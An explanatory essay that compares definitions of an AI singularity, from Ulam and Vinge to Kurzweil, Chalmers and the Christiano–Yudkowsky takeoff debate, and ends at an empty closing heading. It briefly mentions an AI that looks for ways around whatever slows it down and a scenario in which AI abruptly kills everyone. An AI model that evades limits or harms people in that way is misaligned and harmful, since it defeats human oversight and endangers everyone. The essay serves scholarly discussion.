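# When Would an AI Singularity Begin? Definitions Based on Surpassing Humans and on Accelerating Research and the Economy

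## What the word "singularity" has meant

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which artificial intelligence (AI) drives change so fast that earlier ways of life and forecasting methods stop working. In 2026 some heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, said that it had begun. Critics answered that its defining conditions were still unmet. The two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the date, because writers since the 1950s have used the word for quite different things. By some of those definitions the singularity may have started long ago, and by at least one it almost certainly can't happen.

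### The mathematics and the black hole

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function becomes infinite, has no value, or loses some regularity it has elsewhere. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero.

Whether technology reaches infinity at a finite date depends on how strongly its current level feeds back into its rate of growth. Let A be the level of technology. If dA/dt = rA, growth is exponential: A doubles at fixed intervals and is finite on every date. If dA/dt = kA², growth is hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the intervals add up to a finite span. A then reaches infinity at time 1/(kA₀), where A₀ is the level at the start. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews the general case, in which knowledge X grows as dX/dt = gX^φ. X reaches infinity at a finite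 date if φ is above 1, and grows exponentially if φ is exactly 1.

A quantity that doubles every few months will not reach a singular point unless its doubling time keeps shrinking, and even then it may not. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives an equation in which the growth rate of A rises forever but A stays finite at every date.

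Sandberg found few writers, if any, who think a literal infinity is plausible, and he complained that the name "singularity" tempts people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Kendiukhov expects physical limits to bend the curve before it reaches infinity, but he treats the date on which the equation breaks down as a rough date for a change of regime. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, similarly described a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing need become infinite (*Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, 2005).

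The other source of the metaphor is the black hole. In the equations of physics, density and the curvature of space-time go to infinity at its centre, and an article from the Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that our ability to predict breaks down there. Around the centre lies the event horizon, a boundary that no light from inside can cross, so nobody outside can see in. In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) uses the centre to stand for minds so far beyond ours that IQ scores stop meaning anything, and the horizon to stand for events that we can't foresee. The metaphor is awkward for anyone who wants to announce a date, since a traveller falling into a large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon.

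### From Ulam to Kurzweil

The earliest use that later writers cite is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology and changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The passage gives no date and doesn't mention AI. It isn't clear which of them chose the word "singularity", because Ulam put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the previous sentence but not in the sentence about the singularity. Later retellings, including Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, print the remark as von Neumann's direct speech.

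"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value. Ulam and von Neumann, both mathematicians, may well have had that meaning in mind. Eden traces the word to black holes, which fits Vinge's use of it better than Ulam's.

Von Neumann's own published writing on the subject is about geography. In *Can We Survive Technology*, von Neumann (1955) argued that technology had sped up operations of every kind, but that human reaction times and habits still set the pace of most processes. The extra speed therefore went into larger operations that covered more of the earth, and they were running out of room to expand. He was mainly concerned with nuclear weapons and energy. He expected the crisis to grow far beyond earlier patterns by 1980 and thought nobody could say how it would end.

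The link with machine minds came later. In 1965, I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs still better machines. Vinge's bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first use of "singularity" in print to January 1983. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would merely have more technology than they could absorb.

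In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come about fifteen years after human-level AI. He expected human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, followed by a merger of people with their technology, and called this "just the precursor". The singularity would come in 2045, once machines redesigning themselves had made technical progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow. He calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote the book.

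Kurzweil's curve contains no mathematical singularity. Kendiukhov classes it as growth that accelerates forever without reaching infinity, so the date depends on a threshold that Kurzweil chose. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* questions that choice. It says a factor of a billion might do as an upper limit on when something disruptive should have happened, but it is unclear why the events he forecast for the early 2030s would not already count as a profound transformation. One possible defence is that people might keep up for a while with machines of roughly their own ability, but the factor of a billion has no obvious connection to when they would stop keeping up. The publisher's summary of a later book by Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date but describes the singularity as people connecting their brains directly to AI, a kind of merger that he had treated in 2005 as a precursor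 to the singularity.

### Three attempts to sort the meanings

By the 2000s, there was enough confusion about the word that several people tried to clarify it. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided the discussion into three schools based on the arguments people made. Each school had a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
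|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from the present | Nobody can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
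| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits intervene | Good, Yudkowsky |

Although the core claims support one another, the strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out any such description. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, under which progress would by then run at the speed of transistors and outpace the old trend. Yudkowsky objected to definitions offered without an argument. He pointed out that anyone can name a moment "the singularity", but someone then has to explain what follows from it.

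Sandberg sorted the meanings by what is supposed to happen and listed nine: accelerating change; technology that speeds up its own development; an intelligence explosion; the emergence of superintelligence; a horizon beyond which prediction fails; a shift to new forms of organisation; a crisis caused by growing complexity; an inflexion point; and infinite progress. The inflexion point differs from the others because progress slows after it. Knowledge, X, follows an S-shaped curve, dX/dt = r(K − X)X, where K is everything there is to know, and the singularity is the point of fastest growth, X = K/2. After a year of record progress, someone who holds this view could therefore expect a slowdown, while someone who holds the intelligence-explosion view could expect progress to speed up.

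Sandberg also described a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate, passes the human level and keeps going. AI could therefore surpass people without any acceleration, and the equations for accelerating growth don't require machines to have surpassed people.

Eden instead looked for what the accounts share. After several years of conferences and an edited volume that paired each essay with a critic's rebuttal, he concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. That conclusion depends heavily on which accounts count as careful. Neither Ulam's sentence nor Sandberg's inflexion point includes superintelligence. Eden also discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the next step would be more of a break than earlier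 ones in the history of the universe. Still, the formula describes fairly well what most people now mean by "singularity".

The word "singularity" doesn't specify a starting date. Acceleration has no obvious first day, AI might cross the threshold of superintelligence years after the acceleration became plain, and people may recognise a discontinuity only after it has happened. Vinge said in his 2005 talk that if the transition takes years, people might debate exactly when it began and ended.

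### What a definition of the start has to fix

Anyone who says that the singularity has started, or will start in a given year, needs to specify which quantity to measure, what level or condition marks the start, and where it must hold. Most public statements leave out at least one of these.

The quantity may be the capability of machines, the speed of research, the output of the economy, or how far ahead people can predict. Eden's survey of quantities claimed to be accelerating includes intelligence, computation per dollar, economic growth, the total output of goods and even the density of energy flow. There is no reason to expect all of these to turn upwards in the same year. Developers train a modern AI system by running enormous numbers of calculations that adjust it to examples, and the total amount of calculation is its training compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute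 a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a new method gets the same result with half the compute. A company can build a more capable model by buying more chips, by finding better methods, or both. The model's capability alone doesn't show whether AI contributed to the improvement.

People usually describe the level of AI capability with one of two terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary a good deal. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Writers easily switch between the two levels. Transpolitica's chapter opens by equating the singularity with the creation of AGI, but a few lines later its formal definition requires AI "comprehensively more intelligent than humans", which is a higher level. Other conditions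 are not quantified, such as Kurzweil's point at which unenhanced people can no longer follow.

According to Transpolitica, the training organisation Singularity University uses the word for the disruption of a single trade, as when digital photography displaced film, and singularities in that sense are fairly common. Sandberg distinguishes a local takeoff, in which one system or small group pulls away from everybody else, from a global one that involves the whole economy.

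Where one looks matters most for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI helps make more capable AI. Authors differ on how much it must contribute. Kurzweil imagined machines with access to their own design, while a looser use of the phrase covers AI that helps human engineers with their code. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production. AI would probably automate the software loop first, since training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory. Software alone might be enough for rapid and accelerating progress, in which case the process could be well advanced inside a laboratory before any factory looked different.

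A small model by Kendiukhov shows how much these choices can change the date. He measures AI by processor performance, which doubles every eighteen months, and assumes that human engineers start a hundred times ahead. Growth is exponential until AI catches up with the engineers and takes over their work, and then it becomes hyperbolic.

In Kendiukhov's model, AI reaches the human level in about year 10, which he calls the weak singularity, and an infinite level in about year 12, which he calls the strong singularity. If the singularity is defined by the speed of progress instead, the growth rate reaches twice its old value in about year 11. If the model describes one laboratory and everyone else gets each new system three years late, the wider economy has human-level AI in year 13, after the laboratory has already passed the strong singularity.

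The human level of computing power is itself a guess. Kendiukhov cites estimates for the brain from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, compared with 10¹⁷ for a leading supercomputer when he wrote. Each tenfold increase in the estimate delays the date when supercomputers match the brain by about five years. Supercomputers had therefore already passed the lowest estimate, but would need about forty more years to reach the highest.

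He offers all this as an illustration, and processor speed is a crude measure of intelligence. He also doubts one of his simplifying assumptions, that acceleration begins only when AI matches human intelligence. An AI less generally intelligent than people might still be better at designing AI or computers, or might work well enough alongside people. Hyperbolic growth could then begin while people were still ahead at most other things.

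## Starting at AI that equals or surpasses people

People who say that the singularity must wait for "perfect AI" are usually using a surpassing definition, under which the singularity starts when AI equals or exceeds people at all relevant tasks. But "perfect" could mean that the AI makes no errors, matches people at every task, exceeds the best people, works without people, or reaches the limit of possible intelligence. An AI could have one of these properties for decades without the others.

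### What "perfect AI" could mean

The writers discussed below don't require AI to be free of errors for the singularity to begin. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though more often dated to 1965) argued that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good considered machines better at fast, accurate routine calculation and people better at imagination. Engineers had largely solved accuracy in such calculation. A pocket calculator almost never makes a mistake, but it can't design a better calculator, which human engineers can do despite frequent mistakes.

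Matching people at every task is close to the popular idea of AGI, though published definitions tend to require less. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) requires AI to equal or exceed human intelligence only in "a wide variety of cognitive tasks". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and treats it as a step toward the singularity.

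Most of these authors say the singularity begins with AI that exceeds the most intelligent people. Good's ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Vinge wrote of greater-than-human intelligence, and Chalmers uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Kendiukhov defines the weak singularity in his model as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, although he doesn't say which humans he means.

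Surpassing people is different from working without them. A thermostat works without people, while a system could outthink every scientist and still need people to build its computers. Good treated independence as a consequence of surpassing people when he wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Later writers often end the quotation there, but Vinge includes Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it.

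Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, comes closest to defining the singularity by the limit of possible intelligence. He reserves "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time, and suggests identifying it with a society of agents that approximate AIXI as closely as they can. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no computer can fully run. It has the best possible average performance over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more, but it can still do badly in a particular environment.

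Kendiukhov's strong singularity, at which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time, is similar. He likes this definition because AI would by then have crossed any threshold anyone could name. But that also makes it a poor starting point, because all the events people wanted to date would already have happened.

### The arguments of Good, Vinge and Chalmers

Good's argument is short:

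1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs a further assumption about how large the later improvements are and how long each one takes. The argument uses only the machine's skill at designing machines, so it is also unclear why the machine has to surpass people at everything. Good (1959) had set a lower threshold in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he expected the explosion once a machine was "good enough" to start designing an even better one.

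Vinge's argument puts more weight on what people can foresee:

1. Technology will soon make it possible to create greater-than-human intelligence.
2. When that intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster, and will probably include the creation of still greater intelligence on a shorter timescale.
3. So people will have to discard their old models of the world.

He supports the second premise with an analogy. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can try out actions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thinks minds that run such simulations even faster would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals.

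Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might achieve it alone, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the human brain. He called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, and thought they were probably much easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. The superhuman intelligence that his singularity requires could therefore include people.

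These routes make the threshold harder to find. Vinge guessed in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test, yet he put the singularity years in the future. Hutter thinks such partnerships can only be temporary, because the brain's capacity is fixed and the artificial part would eventually do nearly all the work.

Chalmers gave the most careful version. He adds a third level, AI++ or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Then:

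1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation or active resistance was most likely to stop the process.

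The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because, in his example, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain in software isn't clearly extendible either, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. If AI arrives by an extendible method, AI+ should follow without any further breakthrough.

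The third premise presents Good's intelligence explosion as a chain in which human or artificial designers build the first AI+, which builds something significantly more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers notes that the chain could in principle start far below the human level, with any system able to build a significantly better one. He doubts that such systems would exist, and considers people the clearest example of designers able to start the chain.

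### Faster thinking and better thinking

A machine could surpass people by thinking faster or by thinking better. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to any human insight. His "strong superhumanity" requires a better mind. (The weak and strong singularities in Kendiukhov's model are a different pair, since both concern the level of intelligence.)

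Increases in speed can produce a mathematical singularity even if AI researchers never become more intelligent. Suppose the researchers run on the computers they design and double computer speed every two years of their subjective time. As Chalmers explains, each doubling then takes half as much calendar time as the last, and speed becomes infinite within four years.

Hutter considers who would notice a singularity by imagining a simulated world of artificial minds, run on computers that speed up the minds and their surroundings equally. The inhabitants would feel no change, but if they could look out, they would see our world slow down and eventually stop. People outside would see the inhabitants speed up. For a while they could record events and replay them in slow motion, with a growing backlog, but eventually they could follow only coarse statistics. Perfectly compressed information is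 indistinguishable from random noise, so a very advanced society might look like noise from outside. If the extra computing power were used to add inhabitants instead, no individual would become cleverer, though the larger society might invent things faster.

Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from inside or outside. That is a reason to date the singularity by a marker near the human level, where people can still test the machine and understand its answers.

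He also shows that whether intelligence appears to explode can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that a perfect chess player has an intelligence of 1, and that the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. As t approaches 1, the programs approach perfect play and their intelligence stays finite. But if intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I), where I is the old score, the intelligence of the same programs goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter finds the first scale more natural for chess, but he isn't sure whether intelligence in the real world has a similar upper limit.

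### Why start there

The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whose objections Everitt and colleagues review, asks why the human level of intelligence should be special. It matters a great deal to people, even if it may not be special in nature. Everitt and colleagues point out that when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one that is much more intelligent will typically succeed. People have held that advantage over every other species, and AI that clearly surpassed people would hold it over them. That would be a difference in kind even if the machines' abilities had been rising at a steady rate.

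Surpassing people could also remove the last human limit on the speed of progress. That is why growth in Kendiukhov's model turns hyperbolic when AI takes over from human engineers, whose intelligence stays constant. Some economic arguments require AI to automate every task, because people doing even one essential part of the work can slow down the rest. Everitt and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day.

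The remaining argument is that people can't predict exactly what a cleverer mind will invent, because a forecaster who could describe the invention exactly could invent it too. Vinge first saw this problem among science-fiction writers, who had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead and now found it soon after the present. The argument doesn't rule out every forecast, since a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. It also applies only to AI that exceeds people, because AI that equalled them should be no harder to predict than they are.

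These are good reasons to think something important happens around the human level, but they describe different events. The loss of control depends on general intelligence, the end of the human limit depends on AI no longer needing human designers, and the failure of prediction depends on AI having ideas that no person could have. A machine might meet one of these conditions years before the others.

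### If each improvement is harder than the last

Good's fourth step can fail even if every machine designs a better one, as he supposed, because the gains may shrink or slow down too quickly for an explosion. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent gain in intelligence that leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. Alternatively, each gain might stay at 10 per cent but take twice as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, ten generations take 1,023 years and multiply intelligence by only 2.6.

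The time between the weak singularity and the strong one is uncertain for the same reason. In Kendiukhov's main example, the growth rate is proportional to the designer's intelligence, and the strong singularity comes about 2.2 years after the weak one. If the growth rate started from the same value but rose only with the tenth root of the designer's intelligence, the gap would be about 22 years under his formula. If the designer's intelligence made no difference, AI would still pass the human level and keep growing exponentially, but the strong singularity would never come.

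Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the argument's most crucial assumption. As evidence, he says that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance.

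In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the thesis holds through a long series of improvements. He also objects that the example equates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and didn't design computers. He adds that the difference in design ability may not have been small, and that it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

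Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** A billion dollars of research, after inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip researchers kept up their regular doublings from 1971 to 2014 while their productivity fell by a factor of eighteen.
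- **Bottlenecks.** One essential step that nobody can speed up will slow the whole process.
- **Physical limits.** Chips run into heat, cost and the size of atoms, and other routes to better AI will eventually meet limits of their own.
- **Weak returns to computing power.** In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance.

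He also warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue. A well-known 1960 model of population growth projected an infinite world population by 2026, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

The evidence about computing power is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and it isn't obvious which of the two measures the growth of intelligence. Thorstad reasonably answers that anyone who prefers the steeper scale has to show that design ability rises with it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

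Several readers replied to Thorstad in the discussion under Harris's *Summary* (2024) of his paper. Jaime Sevilla argued that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most economically useful tasks and that output can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, only one reason for doubt that the other side had to overcome. He also said that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. Matthew Barnett rejected this distinction because economists generally regard technology as the main cause of long-run growth.

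They also disagreed about history. Thorstad said that the fastest growth ever sustained is exponential, which has a constant rate, and that it was misleading to say growth had accelerated for most of history. Ryan Greenblatt thought that repeated moves to faster growth were a kind of acceleration. Estimates by the economist Robin Hanson, which Hutter quotes, fit either description. In these estimates, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and every 15 years in the industrial era.

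In the Harris discussion, a commenter called RobertM objected more generally that people must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, so much greater intelligence is probably possible. He added that bottlenecks had not prevented superhuman play at chess and Go, and asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would change Thorstad's mind. Another commenter, calebp, argued that the inputs to AI can partly replace one another, so developers short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to produce more.

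The replies show that harder problems needn't stop an explosion, because the number and ability of the researchers may grow faster than the difficulty. They don't show that this will happen, and the room for improvement above the human level doesn't indicate how quickly AI would improve. Thorstad's case is therefore quite strong against anyone who thinks an explosion is nearly certain once AI surpasses people. It is a weak objection to a definition that starts the singularity when AI surpasses people, though such a definition doesn't imply that faster change will follow.

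### Human level is not one point

The best person in the world at a task is far better than the average person, and nobody is the best at everything, so Good's machine has to beat the best person in each field. Machines also have very uneven abilities. Hutter notes that Deep Blue may have been the best chess player on Earth but could do nothing else. A definition that covers all tasks puts the start of the singularity at the point when AI learns the last one, even if that task has no effect on research or anything else that people hoped to predict.

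Chalmers suggests a way round this that doesn't use the idea of intelligence. His argument concerns some ability G, such as programming. It assumes that we can build a system with more G than we have, and that each increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. If every generation then improves by at least 10 per cent, G grows a hundredfold within 49 generations. Other abilities rise with G only if they are correlated with it, or if systems high in G can build systems that have them. Chalmers expects the capacity to do science to rise this way more readily than the capacity to be happy.

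In this version, only G has to exceed the human level. Someone who holds a surpassing definition could accept that and treat only the tasks involved in making better AI as relevant. The singularity would then start with a machine that might be worse than people at nearly everything else, which is much closer to the "good enough" machine that Good described in 1959.

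## Starting at flawed AI that is useful enough

Under a usefulness definition, the singularity starts when AI that still makes mistakes and lacks some human skills speeds up research or the economy by some stated amount. The argument for starting there has four steps:

1. What transforms the world is the rate of change.
2. Flawed AI can raise that rate.
3. Flawed AI comes before flawless AI.
4. So the transition can start before AI is perfect.

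The first step is a choice of definition, so someone who agrees with Vinge that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity can reject that step without disputing any facts. The claim that flawed AI comes first is hard to deny, since every AI so far has had flaws.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that AI can raise the rate of change enough to transform the world while it still has serious flaws. Flawed AI can obviously raise the rate slightly, since even a program that saves one researcher an afternoon does that, but the conclusion requires a much larger effect. Flaws alone don't rule this out, because the people who carried out the scientific and industrial revolutions made mistakes and knew little outside their own fields.

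### Christiano's case for gradual change

The best-known argument for the stronger claim comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he asked whether AGI would arrive through a breakthrough within a small group or through continuous acceleration. He thought continuous acceleration more likely and called it a "slow takeoff", although he had in mind only a few years. AI would have large effects sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because weaker systems would change the world before the strongest ones existed.

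His main reason is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse AI before an incredibly intelligent one, and the worse one should make the economy grow almost as fast. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up research by then.

Investors also have a reason to fund weaker AI. If it is worth spending a certain sum to train AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth spending half as much six months earlier to train AI that could only transform the world.

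Christiano argued that AI's usefulness should rise more steadily than human evolution might suggest. Chimpanzees have brains quite like ours but have never developed advanced technology. His explanation was that evolution wasn't selecting them for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful. He also doubted that progress would jump once people stopped contributing, because by then they would be adding only modestly to what the machines produced.

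Suppose, for example, that people do one unit of research a year and AI does an eighth of a unit, and that AI's contribution doubles every year. Total research rises by 11 per cent in the first year, 20 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third, when AI catches up with people. It then rises by 50 per cent and 67 per cent in the next two years. Growth speeds up throughout, with no abrupt change in the year when AI catches up.

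Gradual change can still be very fast. In a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano imagined AI that doubled the speed of AI research, then doubled it again after perhaps six months, and again after three more. If the intervals kept halving, growth would be hyperbolic and reach infinity in a year. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this sort of progress to the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but steep.

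### The uranium pile

Yudkowsky's main objection is that weaker systems may matter little until they reach a critical point. He illustrated this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942.

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The number k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The chain reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1, unless something supplies more neutrons.

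Fermi controlled k with a rod that absorbed neutrons. Each time his team pulled the rod out a little further, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. When they pulled it out the last twelve inches, k reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. A very small increase in k was enough to make the reaction keep growing instead of levelling off.

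In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky used this to argue against the claim about mediocre self-improvement. He accepted that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before it was great at it, but saw no reason to think the gap would last years. It might be a month, or an hour. A small change by the builder that raises k from 0.999 to 1.001 makes an enormous difference to the result.

He also gave examples of technologies whose near-complete versions had little effect or never existed. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was not good enough to start replacing other ways of finding them, but its successor AlphaFold 2 was. Even good AI may have little effect on the economy if laws and institutions limit the speed of change. He said scientists could already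 design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. He expected world output to stay roughly on trend until AI abruptly killed everyone, in which case economic statistics would never record a transition.

Christiano answered that AI should overtake people as the main source of AI progress when it is about as fast as they are at improving AI. If human researchers take a year to double AI's capability, he saw no reason why AI would need to do it in ten seconds before overtaking them. He compared this to human culture, which overtook biological evolution when it became as fast as evolution. He also thought that most new technologies start out worse than what they replace, and that in important fields people notice them and invest well before they pull ahead.

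He did think a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then changed their minds. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's summary of the debate, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The pile analogy supports Yudkowsky's objection less than it first appears to. Below the critical point, each neutron supplied from outside leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, counting itself. That is 2 neutrons when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If human ideas are like the neutrons supplied from outside, AI well short of the critical point could still multiply human research tenfold. Yudkowsky would then be right about the practical effect only if k rose too quickly for anyone to benefit from the amplification, or if something outside the research, such as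 regulation, kept the benefits from spreading. If k took five years to rise from 0.5 to 0.9, people would see a great deal of change before AI reached the critical point.

Passing the critical point also does not have to look dramatic. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came late, from atoms left over after the first split. Without them k would have been 0.9946, below the critical value of 1, so the reaction could grow no faster than the late neutrons allowed. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

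Yudkowsky similarly distinguished better AI software from the slower improvements that need new chip factories. AI that passed the critical point only with the help of new factories might therefore accelerate quite slowly at first.

Yudkowsky said that he meant the pile as a simple introduction and wasn't arguing that intelligence must behave like uranium. He added that an AI, unlike a brick, may look for a way around whatever slows it down. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* adds that self-improving AI is more complex than a chain reaction and may meet obstacles such as accumulating bugs. The neutron arithmetic shows that large effects are possible below a critical point, but not how large they would be for AI.

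### Who puts the start at imperfect AI?

None of these authors says outright that the singularity starts with imperfect AI. Yudkowsky comes closest, even though he is the main critic of the gradual story. He thought Good's ultraintelligent machine would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, but far more than necessary.

His evidence is a comparison between natural selection and human engineers. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human intelligence over something like 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers are far more intelligent but can try far fewer designs, and about sixty years of work on AI hadn't started an intelligence explosion when he wrote. An AI less intelligent than a computer scientist might therefore start one if it could try many more designs than human engineers can. It could also use each improvement in its next round of searching, whereas natural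 selection couldn't use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan the next mutation.

Yudkowsky also described how this could fail. Mice would probably do no better than chance at modifying mice, and AI might be similarly unable to contribute until it could do computer science about as well as people.

As an upper limit, he imagined an AI equivalent of von Neumann that could think faster than von Neumann did and pursue many lines of work at once. If that AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His median guess was that an explosion would take an AI much more capable than an improved version of existing programming tools but significantly less capable than this fast von Neumann. An AI at that level might be very good at computer science and still poor at other things, such as charming people. He admitted that the guess rested mostly on ignorance.

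However, Yudkowsky was writing about an intelligence explosion, which he distinguished from the general speed-up in the economy or technology that he said people now often call a "Singularity". Christiano doesn't call the early, useful stage a singularity either. In a discussion of his essay, he put the singularity months after AI becomes better than people at everything.

*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, likewise reserves "singularity" for a later stage whose implications nobody can predict. Its author expected AI to master the tasks of AI development one after another, during a messy period of years or even decades that might not end in an explosion. If AI could plan a project with half as many steps and complete each step in half the time, the project would take a quarter as long. But better planning does little to shorten the wait for an expensive training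 run, and the author couldn't say whether superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive at AI development.

Someone who starts the singularity at useful AI can therefore borrow Christiano's argument, but has to supply the definition separately.

### Defining AI by its effects

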